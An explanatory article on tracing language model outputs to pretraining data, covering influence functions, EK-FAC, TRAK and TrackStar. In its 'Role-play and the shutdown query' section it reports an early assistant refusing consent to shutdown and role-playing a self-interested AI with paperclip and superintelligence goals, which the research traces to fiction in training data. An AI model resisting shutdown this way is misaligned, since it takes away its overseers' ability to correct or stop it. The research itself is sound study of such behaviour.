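# Tracing language model outputs to pretraining data, and why it requires the corpus

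## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training data attribution is the study of how particular training examples shape what a machine learning model does. For a language model, the examples are documents (web pages, books, computer code), and the goal is usually to explain a passage the model produced or the probability it gave to one. Developers use attribution to debug unwanted outputs, find mislabelled data and decide what to train on next. It could also become a basis for paying the people who wrote the text. The main mathematical tool, the influence function, dates from the 1970s and comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can move an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into mainstream machine learning.

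### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large models have billions of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software splits the documents of an enormous text collection, the pretraining corpus, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The loss on that prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss on a whole document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a low loss on a text means the model gives that text a high probability.

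Training lowers the loss step by step. For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss on a text would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, which points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest. The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates, moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Training repeats this many thousands of times, each time with the next batch of documents.

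Each training document adjusts the same parameters, later documents adjust them again, and the finished weights don't record which text caused which change. Attribution is an attempt to work out which documents influenced a single output. The output under investigation, together with its prompt, is called the query.

### Two questions under one name

Suppose a model answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". Someone who asks where that answer came from may want a source that supports the figure, or may want to know which training documents led the model to produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which uses the moon question as its running example, calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. Researchers had been using the word "attribution"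 for both.

A document corroborates an answer if it contains the answer word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it. Corroboration therefore depends only on the two texts, not on which model produced the answer. A page that appeared after training ended can corroborate the answer, and the same pages would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

Contribution ties a training document to one particular model. The source must be in that model's training data, and the test is to compare the model with one trained without that source. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to make the comparison. Most existing methods measure how much the loss on the answer changes. The other way is to check whether the meaning of the answer changes. By that test, a document contributed if the model trained without it would output "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would output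 "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length in other units. Loss is far easier to handle mathematically, but it can change when the meaning doesn't, and a method based on loss can flag training documents that have no visible connection with the moon.

The two kinds of attribution could identify different documents. A page that states the moon's diameter supports an output that gives the figure, but removing the page from the training data might not change the output, because thousands of other pages state the same figure. A page of quiz questions with answers in kilometres might have shaped the output without mentioning the moon. The two kinds sometimes overlap, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that a training document that both matches an output exactly and strongly influenced it is good evidence of memorization.

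The contributive question divides further according to how the training data is changed. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture of data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. Most of the mathematics below concerns removing a single document.

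### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model once on the full corpus and once without the document, then comparing the loss on the query. If the loss is higher without the document, the document made the output more likely.

Leave-one-out retraining is impractical at scale because every document needs its own training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a conceptual problem as well. The starting parameters and the order of the documents are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Part of the difference between a model trained with a document and one trained without it therefore comes from chance, and no attribution method can predict that part. An ordinary leave-one-out effect is thus an average over many possible runs. To learn what a document did to one specific model, the experimenter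 has to hold the starting parameters and the document order fixed and change only the data.

Even a perfectly measured leave-one-out effect can miss documents that matter. If a thousand pages teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so all thousand score close to zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, would deal with this by averaging a document's effect over every possible subset of the rest of the corpus. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, note that this takes 2^N training runs for N documents, which is infeasible even for tiny datasets. Practical methods instead estimate the effect of removing each document alone, and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of those individual effects.

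### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It calculates how the best parameters respond to a very small change in a document's weight, then extrapolates linearly to removing the document entirely.

Let the corpus hold N documents, and write L(z, θ) for the loss on document z when the parameters are θ. Training looks for the parameters that minimise J(θ), the average of L over all N documents. Now add a small extra weight ε to one document z, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Write θ(ε) for the new best parameters; θ(0) is then the model as it was before the change. At a minimum the gradient is zero. With ∇ for "gradient of", that condition reads

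∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The condition holds for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 this gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(0)) = 0, and hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves upward in each direction. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Each document has a share of 1/N in the average, so removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/N. The parameters then shift by about (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)). The last step turns a shift in parameters into a change in the loss on the query q. For a small shift, that change is the query's gradient times the shift, entry by entry and then summed:

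loss on q after removal − loss on q before ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θ(0))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

The right-hand side is the influence of z on q. Positive influence means that removing the document would raise the loss, so the document made the output more likely, and negative influence means that it made the output less likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) uses the same convention. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they report how the loss changes when a document gains weight, and this difference regularly confuses people comparing papers. Many authors also drop the factor 1/N, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every document.

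When two texts have gradients in similar directions, an update that lowers the loss on one tends to lower it on the other. A document that the model predicts badly has a large gradient, so outliers can have unusually large influence. The inverse Hessian in the formula adjusts for the rest of the corpus, and Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Where few other documents constrain the parameters, a single document can change them a lot.

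The Hessian is also the computational obstacle. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion times a billion entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. Approximations that need less computation made possible both Anthropic's 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters and Google's search of a whole 160-billion-token corpus. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the order of the calculation also helps, because one can multiply the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian once and then compare the result with the gradient of each candidate document. The search still requires one gradient for every document it covers.

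### Where the assumptions fail

Koh and Liang state that the derivation assumes the parameters are at a true minimum of the average loss. It also assumes the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped), so that the minimum is unique and the Hessian has an inverse. Simple statistical models can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang tested a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits by removing training images and refitting the model each time, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones.

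According to Grosse and colleagues, language models violate the conditions in two ways. They have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well, so there is no unique minimum and the Hessian may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting, so the loss surface may curve downward in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive constant to the curvature in every direction. Applying damping to an approximation of the surface that cannot curve downward guarantees an inverse.

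*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three dominated in the experiments. The first arises because retraining starts from scratch, while an influence function describes what would happen if training resumed from the finished model. The second comes from damping, which penalizes moving far from the current parameters and so changes what the influence function estimates. The third arises when a model has not converged, because retraining then also picks up the effect of training for longer. The other two, the errors from the linear approximation and from solving for the inverse, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

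Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how a trained model would change if it had to drop one document while keeping its other predictions close to what they are now. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but not of the popular reading of the result. A high score describes how sensitive a finished model is near its present state. It is weaker evidence about what a fresh training run would have produced, so researchers in Copenhagen retrained small models without the relevant data to test whether the scores identify that data.

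### A model with one parameter

To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose the corpus is the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ that has to lie close to all of them. The loss on a data point z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the fitted model is θ = 4. The gradient for a data point is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1.

Removing the 10 and refitting gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, so the fit moves from 4 to 2. The gradient on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence estimate adds a quarter of that, −1.5, to the original fit of 4, which gives 2.5.

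If the query is the number 2, its loss at θ = 4 is ½(4 − 2)² = 2. Retraining without the 10 gives θ = 2 and a loss of 0, so the true change in loss is −2. To estimate that change, we multiply the query's gradient at θ = 4, which is 4 − 2 = 2, by the estimated shift of −1.5, which gives −3. Both changes are negative, which means the 10 had made the query less likely. The same steps for the other data points give the following.

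| Removed point | Its gradient at θ = 4 | Fit after retraining | True change in query loss | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | +2.50 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.67 | +1.56 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.33 | +0.72 | +0.5 |
| 10 | −6 | 2 | −2.00 | −3.0 |

The estimates put the four points in the right order but get the sizes wrong. An estimated change of −3 is impossible, since the loss started at 2 and cannot go below zero. The formula keeps the curvature of the full dataset, although the 10 supplied a quarter of it, so the estimated shift is too small. It also assumes the query loss falls in a straight line, when the real curve flattens out, so the estimated drop is too large. Both errors come from removing a quarter of the data at once. Removing one document from a billion is a tiny step, and there the violated assumptions matter much more than these two errors.

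The table also shows the difference between contribution and corroboration. A text search for the query "2" returns the exact match, data point 2. Yet data point 1 had more influence on the query, because it lies further from the fit and pulls it more strongly toward the query. Removing both points as a group moves the fit to 6.5 and raises the query loss by about 8.1, twice the sum of their separate true effects.

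### Why the weights are not enough

Suppose an outsider has the fitted value 4 and the data points 1, 2 and 3, but the developer has kept the 10 private. The gradients of all the training points sum to zero, and the visible ones are 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 6. The outsider can therefore at least infer that some data is missing and that its gradients sum to −6.

The outsider cannot determine which points are missing. If exactly one were missing, it would have to be 10, but two 7s, a 6 and an 8, six 5s, or a 20 and a −6 would also leave the fit at 4. In each case, different hidden points kept the fit away from the query. In the last case, one hidden point pushed the fit up and the other pulled it down. The outsider can correctly compute the gradients for the visible points and rank them, though the exact size of each effect depends on the total N, which the outsider does not know. The point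 with the largest estimated influence is missing from that ranking. An outsider who has only the fitted value knows even less, since any collection of numbers with a mean of 4 would explain it.

In a real language model, the leftover gradient has billions of entries instead of one, so in principle it contains far more information about the hidden text. But it is still one sum over all the hidden documents, and to split it into documents, an investigator would have to propose candidate texts and test them against it. Because developers stop training early, the gradients would not sum to zero even over the entire corpus, so a nonzero total no longer proves that anything is missing.

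The influence function formula also requires the corpus. The weights and the query are enough to compute ∇L(q), but computing ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on document z, requires the text of z. This requirement extends beyond influence functions. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wide range of attribution methods and finds that they share the same building blocks, starting with a separate gradient for each training example. An attribution method scores only the candidate documents it is given, so it cannot identify a document outside that set.

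### What a study needs, and for which method

Every method first needs the text of the candidate documents, and a search for corroborating documents needs little else. Exact matching and BM25, a standard keyword score, compare the output with the corpus without using the model's weights. They therefore take little compute, but they cannot show whether a matching document had any effect on the output.

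Gradient methods also need the weights. The simplest compares the gradients of the query and the document at the end of training and ignores curvature. Influence functions add an estimate of the Hessian, which requires using the corpus a second time. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that K-FAC, a widely used approximation, and Google's TrackStar both take a pass over training data to fit this estimate. Someone with only part of the corpus would therefore also have to estimate the curvature from that part.

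A model's final weights don't show the path that training took. If the model learned a great deal from a document early on, that document may have a small loss and a small gradient by the end. Matlin and colleagues argue that the training path carries information that is lost in the final weights. Several methods therefore use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. TracIn adds up gradient comparisons across checkpoints, weighted by the size of the update steps. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each.

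The most demanding methods unroll the training run, meaning they treat it as one long calculation and differentiate through every step. This requires knowing which documents were in each batch, the order they came in, and the size of each step. The optimizer's state matters too. Language models usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so a document's effect depends partly on what came before it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier formulas assumed a simpler optimizer without these averages, and that this mismatch was their largest correctable source of error.

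| Family | Examples | Needs, besides the text of the candidate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Exact match, BM25 | Nothing from the model except its output |
| Retraining | Leave-one-out, Shapley values | The rest of the corpus, training code and settings, computing power for many runs; fixed starting parameters and data order if the question is about one specific model |
| Gradient similarity | Grad-Dot | Final weights |
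| Influence functions | K-FAC, EK-FAC, TrackStar | Final weights and training data for estimating the Hessian; in TrackStar's original form, also optimizer state |
| Checkpoint methods | TracIn, SOURCE | Several checkpoints and the learning rates between them |
| Full unrolling | MAGIC, AdamW-influence | Starting parameters, data order, learning rates and optimizer state for the whole run |

Using more inputs can make attribution much more accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 and checked each method's predictions against 400 retrained copies. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, which unrolls the whole run, and 0.26 for EK-FAC, which uses only the final weights. They advise choosing the feasible method closest to full unrolling.

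For most models, the lack of intermediate checkpoints is a limit as well as the budget. Llama and Qwen, two widely used families, come with only their final weights. Quirke and colleagues note that investigators can then apply unrolling only to fine-tuning they carry out themselves, not to the original pretraining. A fully open model, whose developer releases the training data, code and checkpoints along with the weights, removes most of these obstacles.

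Attribution requires the training data, though it can be attempted without access to the model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers outsiders who lack the model's settings, its weights or any access to it, and looks for workarounds such as training a substitute model on the same data. In every case, it assumes that the outsider has the full training dataset. The paper leaves out the case of hidden data because it defines attribution as measuring the contribution of individual training examples, and the task is undefined without them. For that case it points to membership inference, which tests whether a given text was part of the training data, but the investigator must already have the text to run the test.

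## Anthropic's 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

In August 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first study to use influence functions on large language models. Grosse and colleagues report that the largest models previously analysed this way were image models with 300 million parameters. They studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic's short summary for general readers, explains that size mattered because most of the behaviour that interested the company, such as reasoning and role-play, appears only in larger models.

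Influence functions had been confined to small models because two steps took too much computation. The first was multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian. The usual method, an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, often took thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The second was searching the corpus. Computing a gradient for every passage takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, which in 2023 cost millions of dollars, and the standard procedure repeated that work for each query.

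### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Grosse and colleagues analysed only the MLP weights, which make up most of the parameters, and treated the rest as fixed. An MLP weight matrix turns M input numbers, called activations, into P output numbers, so it has M × P weights.

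EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and so has no negative curvature. It then treats the weight matrices as independent by setting to zero every entry that links weights in different matrices. This leaves one block of curvature per matrix, but the block for an M × P matrix still has (M × P)² entries.

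K-FAC, an older method that researchers developed to speed up training, shrinks the block by using the structure of the gradient. For a single token, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢ × sⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation at input i and sⱼ is the gradient with respect to output j. The curvature entry for two weights, one from i to j and the other from k to l, is the average of the product of their gradients. K-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients vary independently, so the average of the product becomes a product of two averages:

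average of (aᵢ aₖ)(sⱼ sₗ) ≈ Aᵢₖ × Sⱼₗ.

A is an M × M matrix of the average products of activations, and S is a P × P matrix of the average products of output gradients. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S and approximates the whole block. The software never has to write out this product. To estimate S, it samples next tokens from the model's own predictions and computes gradients for those, because the tokens in the real text would give a different and less suitable matrix.

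EK-FAC adds an eigenvalue correction to K-FAC. A curvature matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, and an amount of curvature along each, the eigenvalue. K-FAC takes both from A and S. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but recomputes each eigenvalue as the average squared gradient in that direction. Grosse and colleagues wanted this correction for text in particular because the gradient of a passage is a sum over related tokens, and K-FAC's two matrices ignore the relations between them. The recomputed eigenvalues reflect those relations because they use the whole sum.

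The software then performs the inversion by expressing the query's gradient in terms of the eigenvectors, dividing each component by its eigenvalue plus the damping constant, and converting the result back to the original coordinates.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights. Its exact curvature block has 4 million × 4 million entries, or 16 trillion. EK-FAC stores 1 million entries for the eigenvectors of A, 16 million for those of S, and 4 million eigenvalues. That totals 21 million numbers, about 760,000 times fewer than the exact block but still about five times the number of weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers also split A and S into two blocks each, which halved the storage for those matrices.

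EK-FAC remains a standard method, although its eigenvalue correction may matter less than it seemed to in 2023. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from the correction in tests on small models, and used plain K-FAC.

### How the researchers checked the estimates

Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the target that Bae and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, which is based on a small adjustment to the finished model. They ran this comparison on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, and both were more accurate than comparing gradients without accounting for curvature.

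In a search of 100,000 passages for the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", 36 of the 50 passages that EK-FAC ranked highest contained keywords from the query, against 10 for the plain comparison. These checks suggest that EK-FAC calculates what it is supposed to, at least up to 810 million parameters. They don't test whether the scores predict the outcome of a new training run, a question the researchers explicitly left open.

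### Narrowing the candidates

Now that the inverse Hessian took little compute, most of the remaining compute went to calculating gradients for the candidate documents, which in this study were 512-token passages. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the compute this took.

One way the researchers narrowed the search was with a keyword filter. A variant of BM25 scored each passage by the words it shared with the query, giving more weight to rare words, and the researchers computed gradients only for the top 10,000. The filter therefore discards passages that share an idea with the query but few of its words before their influence is measured, and those passages are the best evidence that a model has generalised. It also makes queries harder to compare, because when two queries lead to different passages, the cause may be the model or just the keywords. The filter is well suited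 to detecting copied text, however, because copies share words with the original.

The other method, query batching, uses no filter. A passage's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the software can compute it once and compare it with the gradients of many queries before discarding it. This requires holding all the query gradients in memory, and each is very large. The researchers compressed them into low-rank approximations, which express a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. This barely changed the scores and allowed hundreds of queries to fit in memory at once.

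The researchers scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, or about 5 billion tokens. They had estimated from the distribution of scores that, for most queries, scanning 5 million passages would find as many highly influential ones as the keyword filter did. The scan still covered only a fraction of the corpus, and the researchers warn that they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they show.

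Grosse and colleagues wrote in 2023 that saving full gradients to disk would not save time, because loading them took longer than computing them again. They also doubted that gradients would keep enough information when projected into far fewer dimensions, since the inverse Hessian makes most directions about equally important. Two later methods, LoGra and Google's TrackStar, overcame this obstacle. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they project the gradients and store the results in an index, which makes storage the main limit instead of computation.

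### Many passages, each with a little influence

A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For eight queries on the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The answers contain far more information than a score of 1 represents, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned each answer from many passages together. Still, in the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

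The researchers also looked for signs that the model was reciting training text. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case in which an answer copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran six well-known passages as queries, and the top results always contained the exact text.

For one of these, the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top passage was a book review that quotes the line in full. It scored only 0.009, likely because the corpus contains many other copies of the line.

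### More abstract matches in larger models

The best-known finding is that the influential passages change as models grow, from ones that tend to share words with the query in the smallest model to ones that tend to share its subject or theme in the largest. Grosse and colleagues give these examples.

| Query | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
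|---|---|---|
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about the clips on an elevator car | An explanation of the "friendship paradox" that adds up numbers of friends |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another language, Java |
| A joke answer that makes Justin Bieber prime minister of Canada | A post about Nickelback, a band that the answer mentions | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |
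| A plan for making as many paperclips as possible | The word "paper", over and over | An article about the dangers of self-aware machines |

These examples illustrate the contrast between model sizes but don't measure it. Before choosing them, the researchers set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They say they don't know whether those passages were errors or real influences. They applied this rule to every model size, so it can't explain the contrast by itself, but it does remove many matches on a single word. For the largest model, the table also shows the second-ranked passage for the clips, the third for the code and the fourth for the paperclips.

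A translation experiment depended less on selection. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the influence of the same passages again. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, which shared vocabulary can hardly explain, although two queries are a small sample.

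Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, it can also divide a passage's score among them. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread evenly through the network. Matches were most abstract in the middle layers and depended more on shared wording in the lower and upper layers. For the inflation query, the highest-scoring passage in the middle layers discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income, but did not mention the Consumer Price Index. Grosse and colleagues therefore warned against the common shortcut of computing influence only in the last layer.

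### Sensitivity to word order

Word order mattered a great deal, even in the largest model. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name was treated as the answer, the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name.

To test the effect of word order, Grosse and colleagues made up a fact, that Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and wrote sentences that expressed it in different ways. An influence function can score any text, whether or not the model trained on it. Sentences scored high when the name came after the description, even if the rest of the wording changed, but much lower when the name came first. Deleting the description from the name-first sentence did not change its score, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its link with the office.

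Translation showed the same effect. One passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When the order of the languages was swapped, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

The researchers hypothesise that a model uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to work out its predictions, so what it learns about a name in one position does not transfer to the other. They also point out that training might teach a model to generalise across word orders in ways an influence function can't detect.

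### Role-play and the shutdown query

Several queries came from conversations in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant seemed to role-play a dangerous or self-interested AI. In the most discussed one, a person tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and replies, "I would prefer to continue existing and learning."

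For the smallest model, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little or no connection to its meaning. One described Anglican churches in colonial America "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli coalition government.

In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew have to leave. The second passage, about a man dying of thirst in a desert, face to face with a snake, shares few distinctive words with the query, so a keyword filter would probably have removed it. The top passage from the separate, keyword-filtered search was a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. Two other role-play queries, the paperclip plan and an answer about wanting to become superintelligent, led almost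 entirely to articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating, at the level of themes, how characters and AIs behave in its training text. If the reply had come from planning, with survival as a step towards some further goal, they would have expected the top results to include passages about complex plans, but they found none. They call this weak evidence, because no single example would stand out if a model had learned to plan from a very large number of them. They prefer imitation partly because it is the simpler explanation.

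The researchers computed influence on pretrained models as proxies for the assistant that wrote the reply. The assistant was larger and had also gone through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a conversational assistant. According to the paper, the scores help explain why such a reply was available to a model at the start of fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant gave it. No one retrained a model on data without stories about Hal to see whether the reply became less likely.

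Fiction about survival is therefore a plausible source for the reply. The result is not evidence that the assistant had a drive to preserve itself, but it doesn't rule one out. It is also of little use for judging risk, because a model that learned from stories to resist shutdown could still resist it if it had the means.

### Surface features or abstract themes?

Later researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the study. Sindlinger and colleagues cite it as evidence that influence comes largely from a text's surface features, not its meaning. Others cite it to show that, in large models, the most influential documents share the output's meaning rather than its keywords. Anthropic says the study's most striking trend is perhaps that influence becomes more abstract as models get larger.

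The paper supports each reading for part of its results. Shared words dominate in the 810-million-parameter model, which is larger than any of the models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the matches are thematic for role-play, reasoning and code, but wording still matters, because word order has a strong effect and passages that influence simple factual answers often state the fact. So "surface features" is too strong a description of the largest model. But the paper doesn't report how many of the top passages at each model size were abstract matches. In the closest thing to a count, crowdworkers read the top few passages for seven queries and judged most of them relevant, but a passage can be relevant because it uses the same words.

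A more basic doubt is whether the scores mean much. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers attribute the poor results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence functions, since a change in parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour. The point about fine-tuning doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's pretrained models, but the other two do.

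### Avoiding the Hessian with Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid the errors in the inverse Hessian by not computing it. They replace the single trained model with many models that have slightly different parameters, in which models with a lower training loss are more common. They then record each model's loss on a training document and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document made the query more likely.

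In symbols, let the probability of the parameters θ be proportional to exp(−Σ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)), where wᵢ is the weight of document zᵢ and every weight starts at 1. Write E for the average over the cloud. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to one weight gives

dE[L(q)]/dwᵢ = −(E[L(q) L(zᵢ)] − E[L(q)] E[L(zᵢ)]) = −Cov(L(q), L(zᵢ)).

Removing the document lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the query loss changes by roughly the covariance. This estimate does not use a Hessian. When the loss has a well-behaved minimum, the largest term in the covariance is the ordinary influence function.

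For the one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the Bayesian method's cloud of parameter values is a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of one quarter. The losses on the training example 10 and the query 2 have a covariance of −2.97. The influence function gave −3 and retraining gave −2, so the Bayesian method's error is almost the same as the influence function's. Its advantage is that it still works when a model's Hessian has no inverse.

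For a real network, the software samples parameter settings near the trained ones by starting at the trained parameters and taking many small steps. Each step combines a gradient from a batch of training data, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. After each step, the software computes the loss on every candidate and every query, so it still requires the text of every candidate but not a separate gradient for each one. The method also works for attention weights, which EK-FAC leaves out.

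The results so far are mixed. On a small image classifier, Kreer and colleagues' method predicted the outcome of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, which was around five times faster. Their method was less accurate than EK-FAC on a 14-million-parameter language model they fine-tuned, a result they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest models they timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but that comparison covered only 400 training passages and 18 queries, and checking the scores by retraining was not feasible.

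In their ICLR 2026 slides of the same title, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the current limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of text, and say it is unclear how to choose the sampling settings. Anthropic scanned about 100 times as many tokens in 2023.

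## Google's search of a whole 160-billion-token corpus

Anthropic's researchers scanned about 5 billion tokens in 2023, and they would have had to compute all the gradients again for a new batch of queries. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared 5,415 factual queries with every passage in a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, developed at Google DeepMind, computes one gradient per passage, compresses it to 65,536 numbers and saves the result for any later query. It builds on TRAK, an earlier method from MIT tested mainly on classifiers.

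### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, wanted to predict the results of retraining without having to train thousands of models. Full gradients are far too large to store for each training example, so TRAK first shrinks them by random projection. The software draws a large matrix P of random numbers once and multiplies every gradient by it. Each of the k numbers that come out is a weighted sum of all the gradient's entries, with random weights. The compressed gradient of example z is

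φ(z) = P g(z),

where g(z) is the original gradient and k is far smaller than the number of parameters.

Random weights preserve dot products well because the errors they introduce tend to cancel. On average, the dot product of two compressed gradients, divided by k, equals the dot product of the originals. For two gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 1/256 when k is 65,536. This error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model doesn't need a larger k for the same precision.

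TRAK then corrects for curvature in the compressed space. Let Φ be the table with one compressed training gradient per row. Its autocorrelation matrix, ΦᵀΦ, records how large the gradients tend to be in each direction and which coordinates tend to be large together. It has only k × k entries, so a computer can invert it, and it takes the place of the Hessian:

score(z, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p).

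Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on z, so examples the model already predicts well count for less. The full method also averages over several models trained on random parts of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero. As *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out, the guarantee about dot products doesn't automatically cover this formula, because it contains an inverse, which is sensitive to small errors.

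Park and colleagues also tried TRAK on fact tracing, a task from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 300 million parameters, on Wikipedia abstracts and collected the facts it got right only after fine-tuning. For each fact, an attribution method ranks the abstracts, and an abstract counts as correct if it states the fact. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average score over all queries, where a query scores 1 if the first correct abstract is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth. BM25 scored 0.77 and TRAK 0.42.

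The researchers then removed abstracts and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on the facts fell by 10% when they removed the abstracts that BM25 ranked highest, by 12% when they removed the abstracts that state the facts, and by 34% when they removed the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest. So the model could still answer most of these questions after losing the abstracts that the benchmark listed as their source. Park and colleagues suggest that it combined other facts or picked up patterns. For instance, a model might work out what to call someone from Korea after seeing "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian". They add that mistakes in the benchmark's labels may explain part of the result, though probably not all of it.

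### The TrackStar formula

Chang and colleagues kept TRAK's outline and changed several parts. TrackStar turns each text z into a vector

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V),

and the score of a passage for a query is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors. For a passage, L(z) is the loss summed over all its tokens. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count. Multiplying out the dot product of G(z) and G(q) puts R⁻¹ between two compressed gradients, where the influence function has H⁻¹ between two full ones.

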